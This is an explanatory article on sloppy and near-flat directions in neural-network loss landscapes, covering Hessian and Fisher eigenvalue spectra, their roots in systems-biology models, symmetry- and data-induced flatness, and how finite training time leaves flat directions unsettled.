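# Sloppy near-flat directions and finite training time in neural networks

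## What is a sloppy direction, and how does it differ from an exactly flat one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training searches for parameter values that make the network's outputs match a set of examples, and the loss is a number that measures the mismatch. The usual search method, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats, often many thousands of times. Around the point where this process stops, the loss rises steeply along a few directions and barely rises along most others. Physicists fitting large models of living cells found the same pattern in the early 2000s and called the barely rising directions "sloppy". The term is now used for neural networks too.

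A direction here is a way of changing many parameters at once in fixed proportions. If a network starts at its best parameter values and moves a small distance s along a direction, the loss rises by about ½hs², where h is the curvature, the second derivative of the loss along that direction. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives for every pair of parameters. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions that do not interact, meaning that, to this order, moving along two at once raises the loss by the sum of the two separate increases. Each eigenvector's curvature is its eigenvalue, so a network with a million parameters has a million eigenvalues. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, compare the eigenvalues to the stiffness of springs that hold the parameters at their best setting.

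A stiff direction has a large h, so the training data tightly constrain the position along it. A sloppy, or near-flat, direction has a small but nonzero h, so one position along it fits the data best, but only slightly better than nearby ones. Along an exactly flat direction, the training loss does not change.

Much of the literature uses the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian and measures how much a model's predicted probabilities change when its parameters change. Its entry for parameters i and j is the average of (∂ log p/∂θᵢ)(∂ log p/∂θⱼ), where p is the probability that the model gives to an outcome and the average is over the model's own predictions, not the correct labels. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) note in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* that for squared error and for cross-entropy, the standard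 loss in classification, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix plus a remainder. The remainder vanishes when the network's outputs match the labels perfectly, so the two matrices give nearly the same curvatures near a good fit.

### A level valley and a tilted one

Two parameters are enough to see the difference. Take a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and train it to return the input 1 unchanged. The loss is

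L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Any pair whose product is 1 fits perfectly, such as (1, 1), (2, ½) or (10, 0.1). These pairs form a curve, the level floor of a valley. At (1, 1) all four entries of the Hessian equal 1, which gives h = 2 for raising a and b together and h = 0 for raising one while lowering the other. Gradient descent moves down the side of the valley and stays where it reaches the floor, however long training continues. In the limit of very small steps, a² − b² never changes during training, so the starting point alone determines where the run ends. A run that begins at (2, 0.1) finishes near (2.06, 0.49), and one that begins at (0.1, 2) finishes near (0.49, 2.06).

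Now add a small term, as though a few more training examples depended slightly on the difference between the two weights:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² + 0.005(a − b)².

Among positive weights, only (1, 1) now has zero loss. The curvature there is still 2 in the stiff direction, but it has risen from 0 to 0.02 in the direction that was flat. The old solution (2, ½) now has a loss of about 0.011, compared with about 0.5 at (2, 1). If the loss is allowed to rise by 0.0001, the weights can move about 0.01 along the stiff direction and about 0.1 along the near-flat one, because the allowed distance is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature h. The gradient at a given distance is proportional to h itself, so it is a hundred times weaker along the valley than across it. A long enough training run still ends at (1, 1) wherever it starts on this side, but a short one stops at a point on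 the valley floor that depends on where it started.

Zero curvature and exact flatness are not quite the same thing. In the first valley, walk in a straight line from (1, 1) by adding s to a and subtracting s from b. The loss rises as ½s⁴, because the level floor bends away from the line. There are also losses with no level floor anywhere, such as a² + b⁴, whose curvature along b is zero at the minimum although b = 0 is plainly best. An eigenvalue of zero says only that there is no quadratic rise. (Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models with degenerate optima, is built to handle such cases.)

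The product ab is a reasonable small-scale model of real networks. Kühn and Rosenow start from a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, whose output is W₂W₁x for weight matrices W₁ and W₂. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, this gives 400 directions of exactly zero curvature out of 460. They then introduce a nonlinearity gradually by multiplying negative signals in the hidden layer by 1 − ε, so that ε = 0 is the linear network and ε = 1 is the common ReLU network, which sets negative signals to zero. As ε increases, almost all of the zero curvatures rise, roughly as ε². Only 20 stay at zero for every ε, one per hidden unit. They correspond to multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, just as a and b can be rescaled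 without changing ab. On this account, most near-flat directions were exactly flat in the linear network, and the nonlinearity has given them a slight curvature. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) gives a related explanation, in which the small curvatures are what remains after a change of architecture, data or parameter metric breaks the symmetry of a nearby reference case.

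Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the output unchanged on every possible input, so moving along that direction can't affect the network's behavior. A direction can also be exactly flat because of the training data. If one pixel is black in every training image, the weights that read it can take any value without changing the training loss. Gradient descent on the loss alone never moves these weights, so their initial values will affect the output on any image where that pixel isn't black.

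Having too many parameters does not fully explain near-flat directions. Bauer and colleagues describe a linear network of 100 simulated neurons with 10,000 connections, tuned to filter a signal in a prescribed way. Of its 10,000 directions, 9,900 are truly redundant. The remaining 100 affect performance, yet their curvatures still range over roughly five orders of magnitude.

In practice, the line between near-flat and stiff directions also depends on the chosen threshold, so a count of flat directions means little without its cutoff. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, computed every curvature of a small trained network with 4,611 parameters, using a loss that measures drift from the network's own outputs. The values fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap. With a cutoff at one ten-millionth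 of the largest curvature, 37 percent of the directions count as flat, and with a cutoff at one thousandth, 96 percent do.

### Where the word comes from

The idea came from an attempt to model how a cell responds to growth factors. In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, Brown, Hill and colleagues (2004) simulated the chain of reactions in PC12 cells, a cell line that biologists use to study how neurons develop. They fitted the model's 48 parameters, mostly reaction rates that nobody had measured in a living cell, to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The 95 percent confidence interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still made usefully tight predictions, because the data had fixed the few combinations of parameters on which those predictions depended.

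Sloppiness in a single model could be a coincidence, so Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 models from the literature in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*. The models cover circadian clocks, metabolism, cell division and signaling, and each has between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. For each model, they treated the published parameter values as the true ones, simulated the concentration of every molecule over time, and calculated how fast those curves change as the parameters move away from the published values. They used the logarithms of the parameters so that the curvatures measure sensitivity to relative changes.

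All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the curvatures spanned more than a factor of a million, so the parameters could move over a thousand times farther along the sloppiest direction than along the stiffest for the same change in behavior. The curvatures were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear boundary between important and unimportant parameter combinations. The directions also didn't line up with individual parameters. The stiff ones typically mixed many rate constants, so one could not simply remove the sloppy parameters.

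A Hessian describes only the immediate neighborhood of one point, and most of the original publications used parameter values at that point that nobody had systematically fitted or measured. But at least for the growth-factor model, random sampling over a much wider region showed the same pattern.

This makes it hard to get precise predictions by measuring the parameters one by one. Gutenkunst and colleagues considered a prediction about the activity of a protein called ERK when a drug blocks one branch of the growth-factor pathway, which depends on only 24 of the model's 48 parameters. To match the precision of the collective fit, an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within 25 percent, and even one such measurement in a living cell would be hard. If the experimenter measured 23 of them that well but knew the last only to within a factor of a thousand, the prediction would probably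 be useless. This is true for about 18 of the 24 parameters. Separate measurements leave similar errors in stiff and sloppy directions, while a fit to the behavior of the whole system leaves most of its error in the sloppy directions, which affect the prediction least.

More data of the same kind does not pin down the individual parameters either. In an idealized fit that Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated, with a hundred times as many data points as parameters and each point accurate to 10 percent, many parameters in most of the models still had uncertainties above 100 percent.

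Sloppiness also helps explain why some models work with surprisingly many random parameter sets. In a 48-parameter model of how fruit fly embryos form segments, about one random set in 200 produces the right pattern. If all 48 parameters mattered equally, each could have only about a 6 percent chance of spoiling the result. Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008) point out in *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology* that if only five parameter combinations matter, each needs just a 35 percent chance of being right.

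### Why smooth models are sloppy

Neither missing data nor large differences in reaction speed explain sloppiness. The 17-model survey used complete simulated curves for every molecule, so no data were missing. And when Gutenkunst and colleagues set every rate constant and concentration scale in the growth-factor model to one, the curvatures still spanned about five orders of magnitude.

*The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix* (Waterfall, Casey and colleagues, 2006) gives a better explanation using a much simpler problem. Several radioactive elements are mixed in equal amounts, and the task is to recover each element's decay rate from the total radiation recorded over time. The signal is a sum of exponentials, e^(−γ₁t) + e^(−γ₂t) + …, and the parameters are the logarithms of the rates γ.

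With two rates the calculation fits on a few lines. If the data points are spread evenly in the logarithm of time, each diagonal entry of the Hessian is ¼ and each off-diagonal entry is γ₁γ₂/(γ₁ + γ₂)². The stiff direction raises both rates together, and the sloppy one raises one while lowering the other. If the faster rate is r times the slower, the ratio of the two curvatures comes to

(1 + 6r + r²)/(r − 1)².

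Rates that differ by a factor of ten give a ratio of about 2, which is hardly sloppy. When the rates are 10 percent apart the ratio is 881, and at 1 percent apart it is about 81,000. The ratio grows because two exponentials with similar rates have nearly the same shape. The experiment records only their sum, in which a slightly faster decay in one almost cancels a slightly slower decay in the other. Only the small remaining difference in shape distinguishes the two rates in the data.

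Adding more decay rates widens the range of curvatures. For a mixture of twelve common radioactive isotopes, Waterfall and colleagues found that each curvature was nearly ten times smaller than the next larger one, and the smallest was 10¹⁰ times smaller than the largest. This spread occurs even with the correct model, the correct parameter values, and complete data.

For their general argument, they write each parameter as a common average plus a small deviation dⱼ, no larger than δ. They assume that swapping two parameters doesn't change the predictions, as with a sum of exponentials. The predictions then depend only on the sum of the deviations, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on. The effect of nudging parameter j is therefore a combination of 1, dⱼ, dⱼ², dⱼ³ and higher powers. Arranging these powers in rows, with one column per parameter, gives a Vandermonde matrix,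 whose determinant is tiny when the deviations are close together.

The top row is all ones, so to a first approximation every parameter has the same effect, and moving them all together is stiff. A combination that cancels in the top row can act only through the next row, whose entries are of size δ. Curvature scales as the square of the effect, so the curvature of this combination is smaller by a factor of δ². If the combination cancels in both rows, its curvature is smaller by a factor of δ⁴. The m-th largest curvature is therefore at most of order δ^(2(m−1)). This bound falls by the same factor at each step, so its values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

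This is not a theorem about real models. One step rests on a conjecture about matrices that Waterfall and colleagues support with perturbation theory and numerical tests. The parameters of a cell model are also not interchangeable, and the suggestion that such models contain interchangeable groups "lurking below the surface" is a plausible guess. Plenty of models with many parameters are not sloppy, such as a plane fitted to a random cloud of points.

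Curvature depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the model. Fitting a polynomial by adjusting the coefficients of 1, x, x², x³ and so on is extremely sloppy, because high powers of x all look alike between 0 and 1. If we write the same polynomials as sums of Legendre polynomials, which have distinct shapes, every curvature is equal. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* that even switching one rate constant from hertz to kilohertz changes the eigenvalues. The choice of coordinates affects how a network trains under gradient descent, because the steps are taken in the weights as the programmer wrote them.

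### Hyper-ribbons

One can avoid depending on the choice of parameter coordinates by looking at the predictions themselves. A model's predictions at, say, ten moments in time can be treated as a point in ten-dimensional space. As the parameters run through all their allowed values, this point sweeps out a surface. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2009), in *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?*, measured such a surface for a model with eight parameters. Its widths in different directions ranged over about four orders of magnitude and closely tracked the square roots of the eigenvalues. They called the shape a hyper-ribbon. An ordinary ribbon is long, fairly narrow and very thin, and a hyper-ribbon extends this pattern to many dimensions, with each width smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor.

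Smoothness is again the cause. Once a smooth curve's values are fixed at a few times, its values in between can vary only a little. If R is the time over which the model's behavior typically changes, fixing the curve at one more time multiplies the range of values still possible at a nearby time by roughly the gap between the two times divided by R, which is less than one. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, give a simple bound. If the prediction is a power series in t with no coefficient larger than 1 in size, and t never exceeds some T below 1, then all the terms after the first N together add at most Tᴺ/(1 − T). For T = ½ and ten terms, that is about 0.002, however many parameters the model has. *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models* (2018) derives similar explicit bounds for whole classes of smooth models.

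This argument does not apply to neural networks, because a large enough network can fit almost anything, including random labels, so its set of possible predictions is not a thin ribbon. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, conclude that sloppiness in deep networks has to come from the task and the data. Images, text and sound vary a lot in a few respects and very little in most others. The resulting spectrum can still look much like that of the cell models. Bauer and colleagues found that the small curvatures of a trained image classifier have a density close to 1/h, which corresponds to the same even logarithmic spacing.

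For someone fitting a cell model, a sloppy direction is mainly a source of uncertainty, and the right response is to report the whole range of parameters that fit. A trained network is one particular set of weights, so it has a definite position along every near-flat direction. The loss is lowest at one position along each of these directions, but the pull toward it may be millions of times weaker than the pull along the stiff directions, and training time is finite. The network may still be near where it started, having moved only as far as the length of training allowed. Or its position may reflect something about the shape of the loss that holds however training began, as singular learning theory would suggest.

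## Are the flat directions of trained networks exactly flat or only nearly so?

Trained networks have both exactly flat and nearly flat directions. Architectural symmetries guarantee some of the exactly flat ones, and a shortage of training examples can add many more. Correlations in real data produce tiny but nonzero curvatures. For most directions of a large network, nobody has yet measured the curvature well enough to tell the two kinds apart.

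### Early evidence

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, computed exact Hessians for networks small enough to allow it. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units to classify 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. After training, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, which were clustered around zero. Adding hidden units increased the number near zero. In a simpler task, networks with 18 to 434 parameters learned to separate two clouds of points. Two eigenvalues stood out at every network size, and they were larger when the clouds overlapped more. The large eigenvalues therefore seemed to depend on the data, while the number near zero seemed to depend on the size of the network.

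Sagun and colleagues called these Hessians singular, which strictly means some eigenvalues are exactly zero. But a histogram puts 0 and 0.00001 in the same bar. Some eigenvalues were also slightly negative, which is impossible at a true minimum. Training had stopped where the gradient was small but not zero.

Theory for very wide networks gave a similar result. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) studied networks with random weights as the number of units per layer, M, grows and the number of parameters grows as M². It showed that the average eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix shrinks as 1/M while the largest grows as M, and that the number of eigenvalues above any fixed size grows no faster than M. A network of width 1,000 would therefore have roughly a thousand sizable eigenvalues among millions. *Pathological spectra of the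 Fisher information metric and its variants*, by the same researchers and also from 2019, extended the result to classification and found as many outlying eigenvalues as there are classes.

In this theory, the inputs are random noise and the networks are untrained, so most directions can be close to flat without structured data or training. But the theorems only constrain averages and counts, and an average of 1/M could come from either a spectrum of small positive values or one made mostly of zeros.

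### Spectra of modern networks

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so nobody writes it out. Researchers estimate its eigenvalues indirectly.

Bauer and colleagues trained ResNet20, an image classifier with twenty layers and about 270,000 parameters, until it classified every training image in CIFAR-10 correctly. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. For each of 1,500 images and each category, they then calculated how the log probability changes with every parameter, which gave 15,000 lists of derivatives. The overlaps between these lists form a 15,000 × 15,000 table, which is small enough for a computer to handle and has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the estimated Fisher matrix.

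About ten directions were stiff, one per category. Below them, the density of eigenvalues h followed roughly 1/h across many decades and thousands of dimensions, with no obvious lower limit. Training produced much of this tail by making moderate curvatures rarer and small ones more common. When the labels were randomly shuffled, training instead made the smallest curvatures rarer and moderate and large ones more common. The network's confidence alone probably doesn't explain the tail. Cross-entropy does flatten the loss as a network becomes confident (for two categories, the curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), which is only 0.0001 at p = 0.9999), but the network with shuffled labels also fitted its training set perfectly.

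The estimate converged as the number of images increased, which is a good reason to trust the measured part. But 15,000 lists can give at most 15,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so the other 94 percent of directions have zero curvature in the estimate, whatever their true curvature.

Language models give a different curve. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 168 million parameters, including those that translate between words and internal signals, on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used Lanczos quadrature, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian. After m multiplications, the method can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so with 1,200 they could resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest.

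At small and medium batch sizes (the number of text passages per training step), the spectrum had a head of roughly 8,000 large eigenvalues, about the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Their directions lay mostly in the final layer, which assigns a probability to each token. The tail of smaller eigenvalues was spread over all types of layers, roughly in proportion to their parameter counts. The tail had the same shape at every batch size, and the spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training.

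If we rank the directions from stiffest to sloppiest, the curvature of the Gauss-Newton matrix in the tail falls roughly as rank to the power −0.96. For a language model's usual loss, this matrix is the same as the Fisher matrix. For the Hessian, the power is about −0.65. These powers correspond to densities of directions near h^(−2) and h^(−2.5), where h is the curvature. Each tenfold range of curvature therefore holds about 11 times as many directions as the range above it for the Gauss-Newton matrix, and about 35 times as many for the Hessian. Even spacing on a logarithmic scale is therefore not a general law of trained networks, since it would require a density of 1/h, with equal numbers of directions in every tenfold range.

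The difference might arise because the image classifier fits its small training set perfectly while the language model never fits its text perfectly, or because the two use different kinds of data. Meterez and colleagues found that the tails match from about rank 100,000 to rank 10 million, so about 94 percent of this network's directions also lie beyond the matched range. Complete spectra exist only for small networks, such as the one Huang and colleagues measured.

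### Exactly flat by symmetry

Rescaling ReLU units gives only one exactly flat direction per hidden unit. An MNIST network with two hidden layers of 600 units has 1,200 such directions, or 0.15 percent of its roughly 0.8 million parameters.

Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, have a larger symmetry. Each attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, with no nonlinearity acting on the signal in between. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two doesn't change the head's output. For a head with 64 internal dimensions, this gives 64² = 4,096 exactly flat directions. The model of Meterez and colleagues has 12 layers of 16 heads, so it has about 790,000 such directions in total, or roughly half a percent of its parameter count.

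Permutation symmetry is discrete. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged but moves the network to a distant point in weight space, and the loss in between is usually higher. The symmetry therefore produces many copies of each solution but no flat direction at any of them, unless two units have identical incoming weights. In that case, outgoing weight can move from one unit to the other without changing the loss. If the incoming weights are only similar, this move changes the loss slightly, and the direction is near-flat for the same reason that a sum of similar exponentials is sloppy.

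In *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025) studied which directions stay flat when data is unlimited. A "student" network learns to copy a "teacher" of the same architecture, and the loss is averaged over a Gaussian distribution of inputs. A network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 110 weights. If the hidden units are linear, the paper's formulas give only 10 curved directions, because the network reduces to ten coefficients. If each unit computes x + εx², the network is a quadratic function of ten variables with 65 coefficients, so 65 directions are curved and the other 45 are exactly flat.

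No finite list of polynomial coefficients describes a network whose activation function is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve. Every Hessian that Couto and colleagues calculated for these networks had full rank, meaning it had no zero eigenvalues. Most of the eigenvalues were still close to zero, and they moved closer as the network grew. This finding is numerical, not a proof, but it agrees with what Kühn and Rosenow found when they made a linear network gradually nonlinear.

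A forum post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, argues more generally that exact degeneracy is unstable. It offers the analogy that polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, even though a typical continuous function is not a polynomial. The argument works well for flatness that depends on a special activation function or target. It doesn't apply to the symmetries that come from rescaling ReLU units or from the matrices inside attention heads, because these hold for any data.

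### Exactly flat for lack of examples

Near a perfect fit, the training loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs on the training examples. If there are more parameters than outputs, moving the parameters in some directions leaves every output unchanged to first order. Karakida and colleagues state that with T examples and C outputs per example, the Fisher matrix has at most CT nonzero eigenvalues. For classification the limit is (C − 1)T, because the probabilities of the C categories must add up to one.

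For the MNIST network with 0.8 million parameters, trained on all 60,000 images, the limit is 540,000. At least 300,000 of its directions, about a third, therefore have exactly zero curvature in the Fisher matrix. These zeros result from the training set rather than the task, so more images could give the same directions some curvature.

Having more parameters than training examples does not guarantee that a network has exactly flat directions, although people often say it does, and Bauer and colleagues expect true zeros for this reason. Counting guarantees them only when the parameters outnumber the independent outputs over the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with nine independent outputs each, or 450,000 in total, well above the 270,000 parameters of ResNet20, so counting alone does not force any zeros there. The language model of Meterez and colleagues has even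 more outputs relative to its parameters, with 3 billion tokens and 8,192 possible outputs for each, so any flatness beyond its symmetries must have another cause.

### Nearly flat because the data are sloppy

*Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?* (Yang, Mao and Chaudhari, 2022) traces near-flat directions to the inputs. It starts with the input correlation matrix, which lists the average product of every pair of input values. For typical image sets, the matrix's eigenvalues drop sharply at first and then spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a huge range.

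For a linear model that multiplies inputs x by weights w and trains on squared error, the Hessian is exactly the input correlation matrix. Changing the weights by v changes the output on each input by v·x, so at the best fit the average loss rises by half the average of (v·x)². If the model reads two neighboring pixels, each with a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the curvature is 1.99 for raising both weights together and 0.01 for raising one while lowering the other. The second change affects the output only through the difference between the pixels, which is nearly always small. Its curvature is zero only if the pixels are identical in every image.

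In a deep network, each layer receives a list of activations h from the layer below. The derivative of an output with respect to one weight is the activation entering that weight times the sensitivity of the output to the unit it feeds. The Fisher matrix averages products of two such derivatives, so the part of it that belongs to one layer contains the correlations between that layer's activations. Yang and colleagues then bound the sensitivities by the sizes of the later weight matrices. For layer k of L, this gives

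eigenvalues of the layer's part ≤ C × ‖Wₖ₊₁‖² × … × ‖W_L‖² × eigenvalues of the average of hₖhₖᵀ,

where C is a constant and each eigenvalue on the right appears once for every unit that the layer feeds. If the activations have mostly tiny eigenvalues, so does the layer's part of the Fisher matrix. A further theorem bounds the sum of all the eigenvalues, for both the Fisher matrix and the Hessian, by the sum for the inputs times a factor that depends on the weights.

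Yang and colleagues found that the inputs, the activations, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian all had sloppy spectra for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They also trained networks on artificial inputs without a sloppy spectrum. The Hessians of these networks did not have the same wide, even spread of eigenvalues, and the networks did poorly on held-out inputs. This comparison is the best evidence that the data cause the pattern.

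They also counted the directions that the data constrain strongly, meaning those with an eigenvalue of at least ε/(2(n − 1)), where n is the number of examples and ε sets how much the weights may vary before the data are considered. In the MNIST network with 0.8 million parameters, 2,429 directions, or 0.3 percent, met this threshold. *Learning Capacity* (2023) describes these few combinations of weights as tightly constrained and the rest as directions along which the weights can spread out. Up to 540,000 directions of this network can have some curvature, so several hundred thousand could be nearly flat, in addition to those that are exactly flat.

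The theorems give only upper limits on the curvatures, so they explain why most are small but can't show that any particular one is above zero. The layer-by-layer bound also leaves out interactions between layers. The inputs can't fully explain the spectrum, since Bauer and colleagues got a different one from the same images by shuffling the labels.

It is also unclear how generally the eigenvalues of data are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Mao and colleagues found this spacing in the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, numerical representations of short stretches of Wikipedia text, and one-second recordings of birds. But *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes work by Levi and Oz in which the bulk of the eigenvalues of several image sets falls as a power of the rank, much more slowly than it would with even logarithmic spacing. A power law in the data would resemble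 the one in the language model's curvatures, though nobody has derived one from the other.

### What a measured zero can hide

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding errors can obscure an eigenvalue ten million times smaller than the largest. Granziol (2025) encountered this problem in *HessFormer* with a language model of 70 billion parameters. Nearly all of the estimated spectrum was in a single peak, at about 0.01 in one run and about 0.000001 in another. Granziol asks whether the second value is really zero but does not answer the question.

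The small number of steps is an even bigger problem than rounding. These runs used ten Lanczos steps or fewer, which by the 1/m² rule resolve eigenvalues only down to about a hundredth of the largest. The estimates included values near −80,000, so anything smaller than several hundred in size merges into the peak. With more steps, rounding errors make the method find the same eigenvalues again as "ghosts". Meterez and colleagues avoided this by storing all 1,200 intermediate vectors, which took 750 gigabytes for each network they examined.

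Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended such estimates to models with up to 100 billion parameters. They move the weights a small distance forward and back along a direction and compare the two gradients. The typical error is about 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.01 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, and the method cannot detect curvatures smaller than this. It also averages the curvature over the distance moved, and they recommend a distance of about 0.1 in bfloat16. For the loss b⁴, a step of that size gives an estimated curvature of 0.04 at the minimum, where the true second derivative is zero.

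In the language model of Meterez and colleagues, the spectrum, including its tail, looked the same with 10 million tokens of data as with 100 million. The choice of text can matter more. Granziol examined Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. Its negative eigenvalues disappeared with a larger sample of that text but remained on text the model had not trained on. A network at a minimum for one dataset may not be at a minimum for another.

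Even with exact arithmetic, a direction that is exactly flat at the minimum can have a small measured curvature if training stops before reaching the minimum. The loss ½(ab − 1)², for example, is exactly flat along its valley floor, ab = 1. But slightly off the floor, at (1.05, 1.05), the Hessian has an eigenvalue of about −0.1 for raising one weight while lowering the other, and at (0.95, 0.95) the eigenvalue is about +0.1. The Fisher matrix avoids this error and gives zero for this direction at both points.

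Large language models do seem to stop training before they reach a minimum. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in the Hessian. After they rescaled it to match the steps of the Adam optimizer, the largest negative eigenvalues were at least as big in magnitude as the positive ones at medium and large batch sizes. They also tested the quadratic approximation by replacing the loss with a quadratic built from the Gauss-Newton matrix and continuing to train. The quadratic predicted the drop in loss to within 10 percent for at most 2 percent of the training budget when they started from the middle of training, and for 8 to 10 percent when they started nine-tenths of the way through. This is good evidence that the approximation holds for the loss as a whole late in training, but the test could miss a departure from the quadratic in a direction that contributes very little to the loss.

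The loss can still rise quartically along a direction with a zero eigenvalue. At a distance of 0.1 from the minimum, b⁴ has risen by 0.0001, as much as a quadratic loss with h = 0.02. The quartic's gradient shrinks with the cube of the distance rather than in proportion to it, so gradient descent slows down far more as it approaches the minimum.

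## How long does training take to settle a near-flat direction?

A quadratic loss gives an exact answer. Suppose the network is a distance s from the best value along an eigenvector with curvature h. The gradient along that direction is hs, and one step of gradient descent subtracts ηhs, where η is the learning rate. The distance left is (1 − ηh)s. The next step multiplies the distance by the same factor, so after T steps it is (1 − ηh)ᵀ times the starting distance. When ηh is small, this is very nearly

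exp(−hηT) = exp(−hτ),

where τ = ηT is the training time. Eigenvectors don't interact on a quadratic loss, so each distance shrinks at its own rate. Goh (2017) points out in *Why Momentum Really Works* that this produces a burst of progress in the first few steps, while the stiff directions settle, followed by a long slow phase in which only the flatter ones are still moving.

With a learning rate of 1 and 10,000 steps, the training time is 10,000. Three curvatures then give very different results:

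| Curvature h | hτ | Starting distance left after 10,000 steps | Steps needed to leave 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | about 0 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 99% | 3,000,000 |

The first direction is settled, so its starting value no longer matters, while the network has moved almost no distance along the third, which is unsettled. The change from unsettled to settled is gradual. About 90 percent of the starting distance is left at hτ = 0.1 and 5 percent at hτ = 3, which at fixed τ is a thirtyfold range of curvature.

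An unsettled direction adds little to the training loss. At time τ, a direction with curvature h that started a distance s from its best value adds ½hs² exp(−2hτ) to the loss. This contribution is largest when h = 1/(2τ), where it is about 0.09s²/τ. With s = 1 and τ = 10,000, that is less than 0.00001, although the contributions of many such directions can add up.

Training for ten times as long settles directions that are ten times flatter. The number of additional directions this settles depends on the spectrum. In the image classifier that Bauer and colleagues measured, each tenfold range of curvature holds about the same number of directions, so each tenfold increase in training time would settle about the same number of additional directions. In the tail of the language model spectrum that Meterez and colleagues measured, each tenfold increase would settle about 11 times as many additional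 directions as the previous one, based on the Gauss-Newton matrix. Both estimates assume plain gradient descent.

### The cutoff

The learning rate can't be raised indefinitely to save time. If h is greater than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηh is below −1, so each step overshoots the best value and lands farther away on the other side. On a quadratic loss, the largest curvature must therefore stay below 2/η. A direction is borderline when hτ = 1, which means h = 1/(ηT). Dividing the first curvature by the second gives

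(2/η) ÷ (1/(ηT)) = 2T.

If training runs at the stability limit for T steps, directions more than 2T times flatter than the sharpest one will not have settled. For 100,000 steps, that factor is 200,000. The learning rate cancels out because a higher rate moves the network faster along the flat directions but also lowers the largest curvature at which training is stable.

For the small network that Huang and colleagues measured, the cutoff for 100,000 steps lies between the two thresholds given earlier. Plain gradient descent at the stability limit would therefore leave between 37 and 96 percent of that network's directions unsettled.

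Training often runs close to the limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. The largest curvature rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered there. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the curvature rose again and stopped at the new limit of 300. In one experiment, training took 3,700 steps with a learning rate small enough to avoid the limit, compared with 1,000 steps at a larger rate.

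The limit is less exact when training uses minibatches (small random samples of the data), as most training does. Agarwala and Pennington (2024) note in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability* that the large curvatures rise more slowly with minibatches. If the largest curvature stays below 2/η, it is less than 2T times the curvature of the borderline direction. For plain gradient descent, T steps can therefore settle directions whose curvatures differ by at most a factor of 2T.

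### Stopping early resembles ridge regression

Stopping before the flat directions settle has much the same effect as an older statistical method. Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, which pulls the weights toward zero. Suppose gradient descent also starts with all weights at zero. Along an eigenvector with curvature h, each method reaches only a fraction of the best-fitting value:

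- early stopping at time τ reaches 1 − exp(−hτ);
- ridge regression with penalty 1/τ reaches h/(h + 1/τ), which equals hτ/(1 + hτ).

| hτ | Early stopping | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |

The data have almost no effect on the weights in the flattest directions under either ridge regression or gradient descent. The two methods differ most in moderately stiff directions, where ridge regression keeps pulling the weights toward zero and gradient descent has almost converged.

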